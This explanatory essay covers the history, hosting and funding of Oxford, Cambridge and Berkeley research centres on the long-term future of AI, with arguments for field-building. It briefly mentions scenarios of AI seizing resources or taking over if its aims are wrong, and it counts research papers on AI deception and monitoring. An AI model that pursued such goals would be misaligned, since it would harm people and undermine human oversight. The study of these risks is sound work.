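# Building academic research centres on the long-term future of AI

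## What these research centres are, and the main examples

Since 2005, a few small research centres, most of them at the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, have tried to build an academic field around long-run questions about artificial intelligence (AI). The questions concern how AI systems far more capable than existing ones would affect people and societies over decades or longer. Some are technical and belong to AI safety, research on making AI systems behave as intended and avoid serious harm. Others belong to AI governance, research on the laws, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Several centres came to AI through a wider concern with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Of the six main centres, two have closed, one has left its university and three still operate within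 theirs.

### How a centre differs from a department

A university department organises people by discipline, while a research centre organises them by problem, so a centre can have a philosopher, an economist and a programmer working together. Departments teach degrees and appoint lecturers and professors, often to permanent posts, and the university pays for most of this out of its regular income. A research centre usually depends on outside money, and its staff are usually employed by its host, which is the university, faculty or school that signs their contracts and administers the centre's money.

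A centre's host can close it by letting contracts run out. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history of the oldest of these centres, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. FHI opened in 2005 for an initial three years and lasted nearly nineteen. In late 2023 its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed the following April.

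Funders decide how much freedom a centre has while it is open. Centres most want core funding, which pays for their general running rather than for one project. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge had it from the start. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the philosopher Huw Price describes a ten-year core grant that supported about ten projects, each led by an academic and most employing one or more postdoctoral researchers. FHI had much less freedom in its early years. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg recalls staff producing the promised "deliverables" while protecting some time for the questions that had brought them there.

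The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is organised differently. The professors listed on CHAI's *Our People* page hold their posts in ordinary departments of computer science or psychology, at Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. Stuart Russell (2023) reports in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* that gifts from independent donors support the centre and that an outside charity employs his assistant. If CHAI closed, its professors would presumably keep their jobs, a protection that FHI's researchers did not have.

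Promotion, and often the next job, depends mainly on grants, teaching and papers in journals that an academic's own discipline respects. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. FHI was meant partly to shield researchers from such pressures, but it could not do so completely. Members of other faculties sat on its appointment panels, so candidates needed work that those outsiders could recognise. Between November 2005 and July 2007, with only three salaried researchers besides its director, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have been done more to satisfy grants than to answer the institute's own questions.

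Money alone does not solve the problem. At a panel on the first ten years of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, staff were still asking how many of their researchers wanted to become professors and how many would rather work in government or charities (CSER, 2021). A researcher who advises a ministry has less time for writing and teaching.

The line between a centre and a department is not always sharp, and it can move. CSER and CFI now belong to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which does much of what a department does. It runs master's and doctoral programmes, and its *Academic staff* list includes assistant professors and teaching fellows alongside the researchers.

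### A subject without a department

In 2005, people were already asking whether a machine much more capable than its makers would keep to their intentions. A philosopher could have worked on what it means to have an intention, a computer scientist on how programs choose actions, and an economist on how such machines would affect wages, but no field was responsible for the whole question. No such machine existed to study, and a young researcher who spent three years on the question would have had trouble saying which department should hire them next.

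Even FHI worked largely on human enhancement in its early period, when it shared offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, although its members had discussed the risk from AI for years. It turned to AI around 2011. Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder, had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Some AI developers still doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, and Sandberg says that FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer them.

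A subject in this condition is pre-paradigmatic, meaning its researchers do not yet agree on methods, standard problems or what counts as a result. In speech recognition in 2005, by contrast, two teams could run their programs on the same recordings, count the wrong words and agree on which program was better. People who disagreed about the machine and its makers' intentions had no comparable test to show who was right.

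Field-building is deliberate work to create a research field. Sandberg describes it as first persuading other researchers that a topic deserves study and showing that progress is possible, then developing research agendas and new organisations and, if all goes well, helping to steer money and interest towards the field. One small example from FHI is whole brain emulation, which means reproducing the workings of a particular brain in software. FHI held a workshop on it in 2007 and published a roadmap in 2008 setting out what it would require. A second Oxford workshop in 2023 brought together many of the original participants and some new ones. Sandberg reports that activity has grown steadily but that the field remains small and specialised. It is hard to tell how much of that growth the roadmap caused, since neuroscience and computing were advancing anyway.

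FHI's staff thought of the institute as a greenhouse, where they would develop a neglected topic until it could survive elsewhere, then move on to the next. On this view, other institutions should eventually take over the topics of a successful centre for long-run questions. This had partly happened by 2016, when Berkeley opened CHAI. Russell was a prominent computer scientist in a large engineering department, and his doctoral students could now work on how to control very capable machines. There was no comparable place to study the questions about institutions and society.

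### The main centres

Some of these centres have more than one possible founding date. CSER counted from a 2011 conversation between two of its founders when it held its ten-year panel in December 2021, but Sandberg puts its start in 2012. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gives 2018 as its founding year but lists two predecessors, a Yale group from 2016 and an Oxford programme from 2017.

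Figures for the centres' sizes are even less reliable. FHI is the only one of the six with a stated peak, around 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, not counting interns, summer fellows and visitors. GovAI's *Team* page listed 38 names in August 2025. CHAI (2020) reported 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty and around 30 others. That total mixes professors, affiliates and students, so it isn't directly comparable with FHI's 40. CHAI's current list of people is a poor guide to its present size because some entries are years old, including one in which a professor is still due to move to Princeton in July 2018.

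The closest thing to a staff count for the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford is in the publication list of its *History of GPI*, which marks 24 authors as staff over seven years, though they may not all have worked there at the same time. CSER and CFI share a staff list with a third Cambridge centre. That list, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*, had 53 names in May 2026, including administrators.

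| Centre | Founded | Host | Founders | Main disciplines | Approximate peak size | Status in late 2026 | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2005 | University of Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Nick Bostrom | Philosophy, computer science, mathematics, economics | About 40 staff | Closed 16 April 2024 | Sandberg |
| CSER | 2012 | University of Cambridge | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Mixed; work on biological risk, climate change and AI | No separate figure; one of three centres with 53 people between them in 2026 | Open, within the Institute for Technology and Humanity | CSER; Institute for Technology and Humanity |
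| CFI | October 2016 | University of Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley | Huw Price, first academic director | Philosophy, computer science, social sciences, humanities | No separate figure; shares the same list of 53 | Open, within the Institute for Technology and Humanity | Price; Institute for Technology and Humanity |
| GPI | 2018 | University of Oxford | Not named in its own history | Philosophy, economics, psychology | No figure; 24 publishing staff over its whole life | Closed at the end of July 2025 | Global Priorities Institute |
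| GovAI | 2018 | FHI until 2021, none since | Allan Dafoe | International politics, regulation, technology policy | 38 people in August 2025 | Independent non-profit | GovAI |
| CHAI | 2016 | University of California, Berkeley, within the Berkeley AI Research Lab | Stuart Russell | Computer science, with some psychology and cognitive science | 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliates and about 30 others in 2020 | Open | CHAI; Russell |

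### How one centre led to another

CSER began with a conversation about global catastrophic risk between Price and the investor Jaan Tallinn in the back of a Copenhagen taxi. They then joined forces with the astronomer Martin Rees. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been the administrator of Oxford's FHI, became CSER's founding executive director, and Sandberg credits him with a large part in making the centre real. Price, Tallinn and Rees had the idea and the standing, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had experience of helping to run such a place. CFI then grew out of CSER. According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), staff at CSER and at CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities and social sciences research centre, developed the proposal for CFI as a stand-alone centre. Price directed CFI from its launch until October 2021, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.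 Cambridge brought the two centres back together in November 2023, when it launched the institute that now houses both, according to CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023).

In Oxford, the clearest example of one centre growing out of another is GovAI, which began within FHI. Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up its AI governance programme, which grew into the institute's largest team and became independent in 2021. At first the relaunched GovAI shared a building with FHI and GPI, and its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still an FHI research fellow. GPI seems to have started separately, since there is no parent organisation in its published history. CHAI did not grow out of any of the other centres either, but Russell had given the keynote at a conference that FHI hosted in 2013 and was a collaborator on the CFI project. CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches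 Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is dated 29 August, some weeks before CFI opened with Berkeley as a partner. People have continued to move between the centres. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist on GPI's staff, now has a post at CFI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and the former FHI philosopher Toby Ord were both on GovAI's board in 2025.

The six centres are weak evidence for general rules because there are so few of them, five began in Oxford or Cambridge, and they shared people and ideas too freely to count as separate trials. If four centres share a practice, it may have worked independently in each, or one person may have brought it from one to the next. The histories also come largely from insiders. Sandberg describes his as something like an oral history, neither unbiased nor complete, and he tells the story of FHI's closure from the institute's side, not the Faculty's.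 CSER's account of its first decade reports a panel of two co-founders, the executive director and an early postdoctoral researcher.

Insiders also give different reasons for GovAI's departure from Oxford. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the Philosophy Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. In its announcement at the time, GovAI said that the move began when the AI company DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior post, which the university would not let him combine with his Oxford one. Both may be true, but someone planning a new centre would draw a different lesson from each. These accounts all concern centres that found a host and a funder. Groups that had similar plans but found neither are missing from the record, so it cannot show what set the successful founders apart.

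## Why put a group of researchers on long-run questions about AI

The founders of these centres had to ask donors and universities for money to study machines that nobody had built. They argued that the stakes were high and hardly anyone was working on the problem, that useful ideas and trained people would take years to produce, and that researchers would achieve more together than scattered across departments. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject another. The claim that hardly anyone is working on the problem has weakened most, because the field is now much larger.

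### High stakes and little attention

By 2016 FHI had three tests for choosing a question, which Sandberg reprints from its website. The question had to be critically important for humanity's future, it had to be unduly neglected, and the researchers had to have some idea how to reach an answer or at least a useful insight. Asteroid impacts, for example, could kill everyone, but they are not unduly neglected because astronomers already study them. The third test rules out questions that people neglect because nobody can make progress on them.

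Price (2013), one of CSER's founders, set out what is at stake in a newspaper essay, *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*. He argued that human intelligence explains why people dominate their environment, and that it is a product of biological accidents and limits. He thought technology would probably offer a way round those limits, either by altering human minds or by producing machines of comparable ability. He saw no compelling grounds for confidence that people would come through this change in reasonable shape. He answered the objection that machines would always lack something human by saying that an automated furniture factory would not need to write philosophy to seize resources that people depend on.

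Price claimed no great expertise, and he had seen no strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. A Cambridge zoologist Price met worried about designer bacteria and found the risk from AI far-fetched. Price concluded only that nobody could rule the danger out, so some people should study it. He borrowed Tallinn's comparison to wearing a seat belt, which is sensible even though accidents are rare. The comparison is only partly convincing, because crash data show that seat belts work and nobody had similar evidence about research centres.

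CFI's founders made the same case more dramatically. Stephen Hawking said at its launch that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which, according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016). Price called the creation of machine intelligence a "once-in-a-planet's-lifetime event". Earlier, when Cambridge announced CFI's £10 million grant, he had said that people had "barely begun to consider" the ramifications of machine intelligence, "good or bad", according to the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*.

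Reducing extinction risk is not automatically more valuable when the risk is high. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that pessimism about the risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose, for example, that each century humanity survives has value *v* and that every century carries the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20 per cent, removing a tenth of the present century's risk raises this value from 4*v* to 4.1*v*. If *r* is 1 per cent, removing a tenth raises it from 99*v* to 99.1*v*. The gain is 0.1*v* in both cases, although the first reduction is twenty times as large, because the people it saves still face a 20 per cent risk in the next century.

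Someone who expects a much larger gain has to believe that the danger is unusually high now and will later fall. Martin Rees held at least the first half of this view. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us*, he thought the present century special because one species can now determine the planet's future. Thorstad, however, is arguing against the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. A centre the size of CFI, whose grant came to about £1 million a year, can be justified by a weaker claim, such as that it has a small chance of protecting people alive today.

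### How much one more researcher adds

The argument from neglect also assumes that returns diminish because the first people in a field solve its easiest problems and leave harder ones to those who follow. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, turned this into what he called a law of logarithmic returns. He proposed that in a field with many dissimilar problems, the total benefit *B* grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources *R*, so that *B* = *a* log *R* + *c*, where *a* and *c* are constants. Each doubling of resources therefore adds about the same benefit.

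The value of one more researcher is the slope of that curve, *a*/*R*. A newcomer adds *a*/50 to a field of 50 people, which is only slightly larger than FHI at its peak, and *a*/1,100 to a field of 1,100, which is 22 times less. In 2025, organisations concerned with AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The total in 2022 was about 400, so on the logarithmic assumption, a researcher who joined in 2025 added a little over a third as much as one who joined in 2022.

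Such counts are rough. They miss university researchers who study AI safety outside dedicated organisations, as well as many Chinese groups. They also include some people who mostly study other things. CFI counts as 25 people, for example, though perhaps only a quarter of them work on the governance of very advanced AI.

The field has probably kept growing since 2025, judging by the number of published papers. At three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), the share of accepted papers about AI safety rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 6.1 per cent in 2025 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, not yet counting NeurIPS. An automated classifier identified these papers from their titles and abstracts, so the figures depend on what it counted as safety. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in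 2026. Most of the growth now seems to come from researchers whom a count of safety organisations would miss, so the field is probably larger than 1,100 and the value of one more researcher even lower.

The logarithmic law needs testing. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had inferred it in 1978 from the history of science, in which first-rate discoveries accumulated at a steady rate while the resources devoted to science grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt found a similar pattern in newly approved American drugs. However, he offered his law as a first approximation and expected it to fail at the very beginning of a field, where these centres were working, and at the very end. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. Under a square-root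 rule, the advantage of joining a field of 50 falls from a factor of 22 to about 4.7.

The value of one more researcher, compared with one who joins a field of 1,100, would be:

| Size of the field | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 4.7 |
| 400 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,100 | 1 | 1 |

Neither column measures AI safety research. The number of leading contributors is a doubtful substitute for progress, as Cotton-Barratt admits. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* makes the more basic criticism that the picture of researchers picking the low-hanging fruit largely "assumes the conclusion". It is still reasonable to expect an early researcher to add more than a late one, but a funder should not rely on a factor of twenty.

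The formulas also leave out what would have happened without the centre. Cotton-Barratt points out that if one group does not do a piece of research now, another will probably do it later. In that case, the centre just makes the result available sooner, which matters only if people need it by a certain date.

### Why start years before the machines exist

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) concluded that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work on existential risks early. Nobody knows when each risk will arrive, and more people will probably work on these risks in future, when each extra person will add less.

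Toby Ord had already examined when this holds, in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He took seriously the objection that it was too early to learn anything useful. He wrote that someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then discover that AI was not the main danger, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He called this nearsightedness and thought it could make specific research done in 2014 worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

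Ord answered that other kinds of work gain from an early start. Changing a field's direction is worth more before people have spent years on the wrong one, and researchers trained early have longer to use their training. He thought an hour of recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later work, but warned that fast growth could also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Some research also has to be done in sequence, though Ord was least sure of this point because examples from business suggested lead times of only a couple of years.

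On this view, a centre founded in 2014 should have put most of its effort into training people and deciding what to study, and done some specific research to find out whether the danger was credible and to win academic respect. That is a good argument for a university centre, which already has students and supervisors, but a weaker one for a centre whose researchers each spend several years on one technical proposal.

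The advice also depended on how much time was left. Ord cited an FHI survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), his own median for transformative AI was 2038. By this he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The two dates are only loosely comparable because the definitions differ, but the time remaining has fallen from 26 years to 12. His 80 per cent range is 3 to 100 years.

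AI governance is Ord's best example of a field that needed an early start. When he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before the 2026 essay, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. Without that start, it might still have grown quickly once AI became a political issue, but governments would have had to wait for people to learn the subject.

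In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gives an older example of a useful idea that came slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear-capable bombers, and each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually someone suggested sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people find such solutions only after considering a problem for a long time. A single anecdote cannot establish that, but it makes sense to start thinking about verification before a treaty is needed.

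### Why bring the researchers together

According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), its founders set out "to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources", and some of the university's reputation, towards ensuring that humanity has a long-term future. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a notice for a public lecture by the founders, described the aim more broadly as bringing "a fraction of humanity's talents" to bear on the task.

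The argument for such a group assumes that people with the relevant knowledge already exist but seldom work on the problem together. Price saw his role as connecting Tallinn's acquaintances in computing with Rees's in science. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) then applied the idea across four universities, giving their researchers a shared organisation and purpose. CFI's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* gives the centre's aim as assembling "the best of human intelligence" to make the most of machine intelligence.

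A famous university's reputation can help a centre before it has many staff. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015. By then CSER had helped organise a conference in Puerto Rico, which led to an open letter supporting work on safe and beneficial AI, signed by thousands of researchers and others. Some AI developers did not regard the subject as science, and the names of Cambridge, Rees and Hawking may have helped its credibility as much as an early paper.

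There is less evidence that gathering people together improves the research itself. Sandberg remembers that when FHI was at its fullest, he often failed to reach his office in the morning because colleagues drew him into conversations about research. But he also writes that outside associates did most of the field-building on many of FHI's topics, and that one of the institute's key roles was to be a stable home they could visit. A small centre with many visitors might therefore provide much of the benefit of a large one. Gathering people who chose one another for their interest in a speculative subject is also risky, because they may share the same mistakes.

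The Leverhulme Trust gave different reasons for funding CFI, one of four centres that won its competition for "bold, disruptive thinking". In Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*, the Trust's director, Gordon Marshall, called the new centres an investment in discovery-led research at a time when scholarly funding was under great pressure, and praised their mixture of disciplines and countries. Founders may not need to convince every funder that AI threatens human survival if they can show that the research is original and hard to fund elsewhere.

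### Speculation and present harms

Critics could reasonably ask how anyone would know if these researchers were wrong. Some claims about distant events spread much more widely than their evidence justifies. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working in an Oxford programme on future technology that began in 2011 as an FHI project, developed a way to estimate which jobs machines might take over. Their method led to the claim that 47 per cent of jobs could be at risk, which Sandberg describes as widely cited and misunderstood.

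One reply is that much of the research does not try to predict anything. A researcher can ask what the makers of a self-improving machine would need to know before switching it on. Others can find faults in the answer even if nobody ever builds the machine. But they cannot check whether the researcher has imagined the right kind of machine.

Technical researchers can defend work on long-run questions better than they could in 2005, because they can now experiment on existing systems. Among the conference papers, the number on deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities and the monitoring of systems in use has grown from almost none to 142. It is still uncertain how well such results apply to much more capable systems. Researchers who study how a parliament would respond to those systems still cannot run comparable experiments.

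Another complaint is that attention to future machines distracts from the harm AI already does. CFI's founders tried to address both. In his speech at the launch, Hawking mentioned autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, and economic disruption, as well as an AI whose will might conflict with human will. CFI's first projects included one on regulating autonomous weapons and another on trust and transparency. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that CFI would put CSER's work on high-level AI in a broader context.

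Stephen Cave of CFI and Ó hÉigeartaigh later defended this approach in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that dividing the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake because the two sets of problems are connected. A method for explaining why a program refused someone a loan, for instance, might also help show what a far more capable system was trying to do.

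In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mislead because they combine how advanced AI systems are with how soon, how certain and how extreme their effects will be. For example, a government might use existing face-recognition software to crush its opponents and stay in power for generations. A centre that sorts its projects into near-term and long-term could easily put this one in the wrong group, or leave it out, because the technology is current but its effects could be extreme and long-lasting.

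Better labels do not settle how to divide a budget. Leverhulme's money came from an open competition, so CFI's success meant that another proposal was not funded, though that proposal may not have been about AI. A donor who gives only to reduce existential risk would probably not have paid for research on unfair loan decisions. Long-run and present problems do compete for the attention of journalists and ministers, so the complaint is more plausible there.

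### What is left of the case in late 2026

The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, a fundraising page, still describes CSER as founded on the conviction that existential risks need far more scientific investigation than they receive. That is now harder to maintain for AI as a whole. By 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had the equivalent of about 75 people working on AI safety and governance, nearly twice FHI's staff at its peak, and the European AI Office had about 50 working on governance. Google DeepMind researchers had contributed to 107 of the safety papers at the three conferences, OpenAI researchers to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51. A new university group doing the same work as these organisations would add little.

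Some topics still account for very few papers. Across all eight years, the conferences accepted 657 safety papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, but only 8 on strategy and forecasting and 2 on the welfare of AI systems. Researchers on strategy and welfare often publish elsewhere, so the real gap must be narrower. Still, the number of people working on a proposed topic is more useful to a founder than the size of the whole field. It also helps to ask who else would fund the work. A company has an obvious reason to fund research that makes its products reliable, and a ministry has an obvious reason to fund advice on a decision it faces. Neither has as clear a reason to fund ten years of work on how societies should share power after machines can do most jobs.

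Whether there is time for ten years of work depends on when transformative AI arrives. Ord's 2026 essay lists projects that pay off only after several years, such as founding a research field, completing a doctorate and training students. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, which would give a five-year programme roughly four chances in five of finishing first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects rapid progress, gives a median estimate of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On that estimate, a five-year programme that began in 2026 would more likely than not finish too late to influence how that AI was built. But he also gives a one in ten chance that it will come after 2050, so even he has some reason to want long projects started.

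Ord suspects that the people already working on AI risk may be betting too heavily on an early arrival. In the August interview with Wiblin, however, he agreed that work aimed at an early arrival has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, and he recommended a balanced portfolio. Slow research may therefore not be the neglected kind, but university centres are better placed than most organisations to do it, provided that their funding lasts. Sandberg concludes from FHI's experience that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than a large sum.

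Long horizons are also a reason to keep some researchers outside companies and governments. Ord writes in his Forethought essay that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the industry and different politicians may hold office. He therefore advises people planning for that possibility to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now. An academic who concludes that a company should not build its next system can publish that conclusion without the company's permission, while an employee has to persuade the people who fund both the system and the research.

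A university centre that is independent of the AI companies can still depend on one foundation's view of which topics matter. Among the safety papers at the three conferences, 120 acknowledge support from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and only 10 acknowledge the next most common philanthropic funder.

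## Choosing a host, a structure and the first money

A founder has to decide who will employ the researchers, who will pay them and for how long, and whether one university or several will do the work. Each choice limits the others. For example, the host's rules affect whom the centre can hire, and a three-year grant will attract few people who want a settled career. Between 2005 and 2016, five groups of founders each made these choices differently. Four built centres with their own researchers, and the fifth set up a study at Stanford University that recruits a new panel every five years.

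### A small institute inside a faculty

FHI's first money came from a single donor, James Martin, a writer on technology. He gave it through what was then called the James Martin 21st Century School at Oxford. Sandberg recalls that Martin also argued for the institute whenever he visited Oxford. The School supported several institutes, most of them on specific topics, and FHI's role was to look for long-term issues that cut across them. The Faculty of Philosophy employed FHI's staff.

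This is a cheap way to begin because a faculty already has a payroll, offices and a name that outsiders recognise. A donor can pay for three years without asking the university to create anything permanent. But the institute has to follow its host's rules. Although the School encouraged FHI to combine disciplines, the Faculty controlled appointments. Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to make senior appointments in disciplines that belonged to other faculties, which is a serious handicap for an interdisciplinary institute.

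FHI was also poor for most of its first decade. Sandberg gives these main sources of income up to 2016:

| Source | Years | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | £0.19 million |
| Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | £0.4 million |
| Amlin, an insurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | £0.3 million over three years |
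| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76 million | Irregular |

A private donor also gave the technology programme £225,000, which may already be included in the £0.76 million, so the total is either about £4.2 million or about £4.4 million. Sandberg gives the split as 60 per cent from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. Those shares leave out the EU money for ENHANCE, FHI's early project on human enhancement. They also seem to leave out $1.8 million that FHI researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

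FHI made up the shortfall with project grants, which affected what its researchers studied. The Oxford part of the ENHANCE project was about improving human thinking. It ended in 2008, but FHI only began to wind down its work on the subject around 2010, when enhancement looked likely to matter less in the coming years than AI or global catastrophes. The grant was not the only reason for this work, since Sandberg lists enhancement among the institute's three main early interests. But FHI had so few researchers that every paper for ENHANCE took time from other research.

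The partnership with Amlin took FHI further from its own questions. Insurers rely on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, so a mistake in one model could hurt many companies at once. Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013) announced a three-year project that would pay for three full-time researchers and a project leader. Amlin's money came to three-quarters of what the Martin School's technology programme was providing each year. The main product was a white paper by a working party of 30 academics and practitioners, according to Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). Sandberg considers the research useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to another Oxford institute. The project ran while Bostrom was finishing and publishing *Superintelligence* and FHI was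 trying to establish AI safety as a subject.

Taking such grants can make it harder for a centre to stop relying on them. Sandberg reprints a comment from FHI's early years in which the writer explains that the institute had too little private money, so it had to chase academic grants and do less relevant work to get them. The writer feared that this work would then discourage private donors.

Restricted money can also help if the restriction is close to what the centre already wants to do. The Martin School's programme on long-range technological change brought the philosopher Vincent Müller to Oxford, and Sandberg gives him much of the credit for FHI's successful conferences on AI. A founder who is offered a project grant could ask whether the centre would choose the same project with unrestricted money. FHI would probably have chosen the technology programme but not the Amlin project.

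FHI's income grew substantially only after *Superintelligence* succeeded, nine years after the institute opened. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, though limits on hiring in the Faculty left much of the second grant unspent. A founder who copies FHI can expect several years with little money and needs a donor who will extend the first grant, as the Martin School did.

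### Announcing a centre before the money exists

CSER's founders, Price, Rees and Tallinn, announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. Tallinn then made a seed gift, a first donation meant to keep the project going while its founders looked for larger sums. It paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and staff time to write grant applications.

The founders relied on existing institutions for most of what else they needed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed to act as manager for six to twelve months while still working at FHI. Tallinn's gift paid for part of his time, and FHI could use that money to hire part-time staff to cover for him. Cambridge's humanities centre, CRASSH, became the host and provided practical support. Another Cambridge body, the Centre for Science and Policy, offered to help with contacts in government.

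In January 2013 CSER and FHI jointly asked the European Research Council, which funds academic research with EU money, to support a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The bid gave them a reason to recruit Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist known for his work on sustainability and obligations to future generations, who joined Price, Rees and Bostrom as a project leader. CSER's advisory board included Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers.

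The announcement let academics who had never heard of the idea offer to help, and it let the bid name a centre instead of a few interested professors. Tallinn did not have to pay for a full research team before anyone knew whether Cambridge would accept one.

The drawback was that CSER's first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, almost three years after the announcement. By the summer of 2013 people were asking what had happened since the launch. The European bid had passed two rounds, and CSER hoped to hire a full team the following spring if the bid succeeded. Rees and Price could survive the delay because they had secure positions and established reputations. Two junior lecturers would probably find it harder to persuade the next funder after such a delay.

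The largest benefit of Tallinn's gift may have been indirect. As CSER's executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh worked with Price on the winning proposal for CFI. We can't know how much of that success came from the gift, but it had helped create a job in Cambridge for someone who could write such a proposal.

CSER still hires people on project money. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026) advertises a CSER post in a programme funded by the British government's research funding agency. The researcher will help local authorities across the UK use academic evidence in areas such as resilience, preparedness and AI. The contract ends in July 2029 because funding is limited. The work is closer to CSER's purpose than insurance models were to FHI's, since local authorities have to prepare for disasters, but helping them use evidence is still fairly distant from studying human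 extinction.

### One long grant shared between universities

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, awarded Cambridge £10 million over ten years for CFI in late 2015, before the centre opened. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) described the plan in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*. Price and Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering, would lead the centre from Cambridge. Bostrom would lead the group at Oxford, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell the one at Berkeley. In this hub-and-spoke structure, one university leads and the others run parts of the work.

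Each of the ten or so projects had its own academic leader. The topics Price lists range from how to align AI reliably with human values to the stories people tell about intelligent machines. Most projects involved more than one university or an outside partner, so they also brought other researchers into the subject.

The structure avoids one of FHI's problems, because no single faculty has to employ every kind of specialist. An engineer can work in an engineering department and a philosopher in a philosophy department. Russell, who would have been unlikely to leave Berkeley for a new British centre, could join without moving. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant's ten years of secure funding to be a big step towards letting talented people build lasting careers in the subject.

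A large grant can still pay for very little in each place when it is split between several. The original plan was for about ten new postdoctoral posts across four universities and elsewhere, or roughly one per project. The academics in charge had other research and teaching to do. Russell's support from the Leverhulme Trust, presumably his share of CFI's grant, was about $1.5 million over ten years. That came to $150,000 a year, or £100,000 at the exchange rate Ó hÉigeartaigh used, which is enough for one researcher and perhaps part of a second. Researchers in such a small group are likely to spend more time with their own department than with colleagues in Cambridge.

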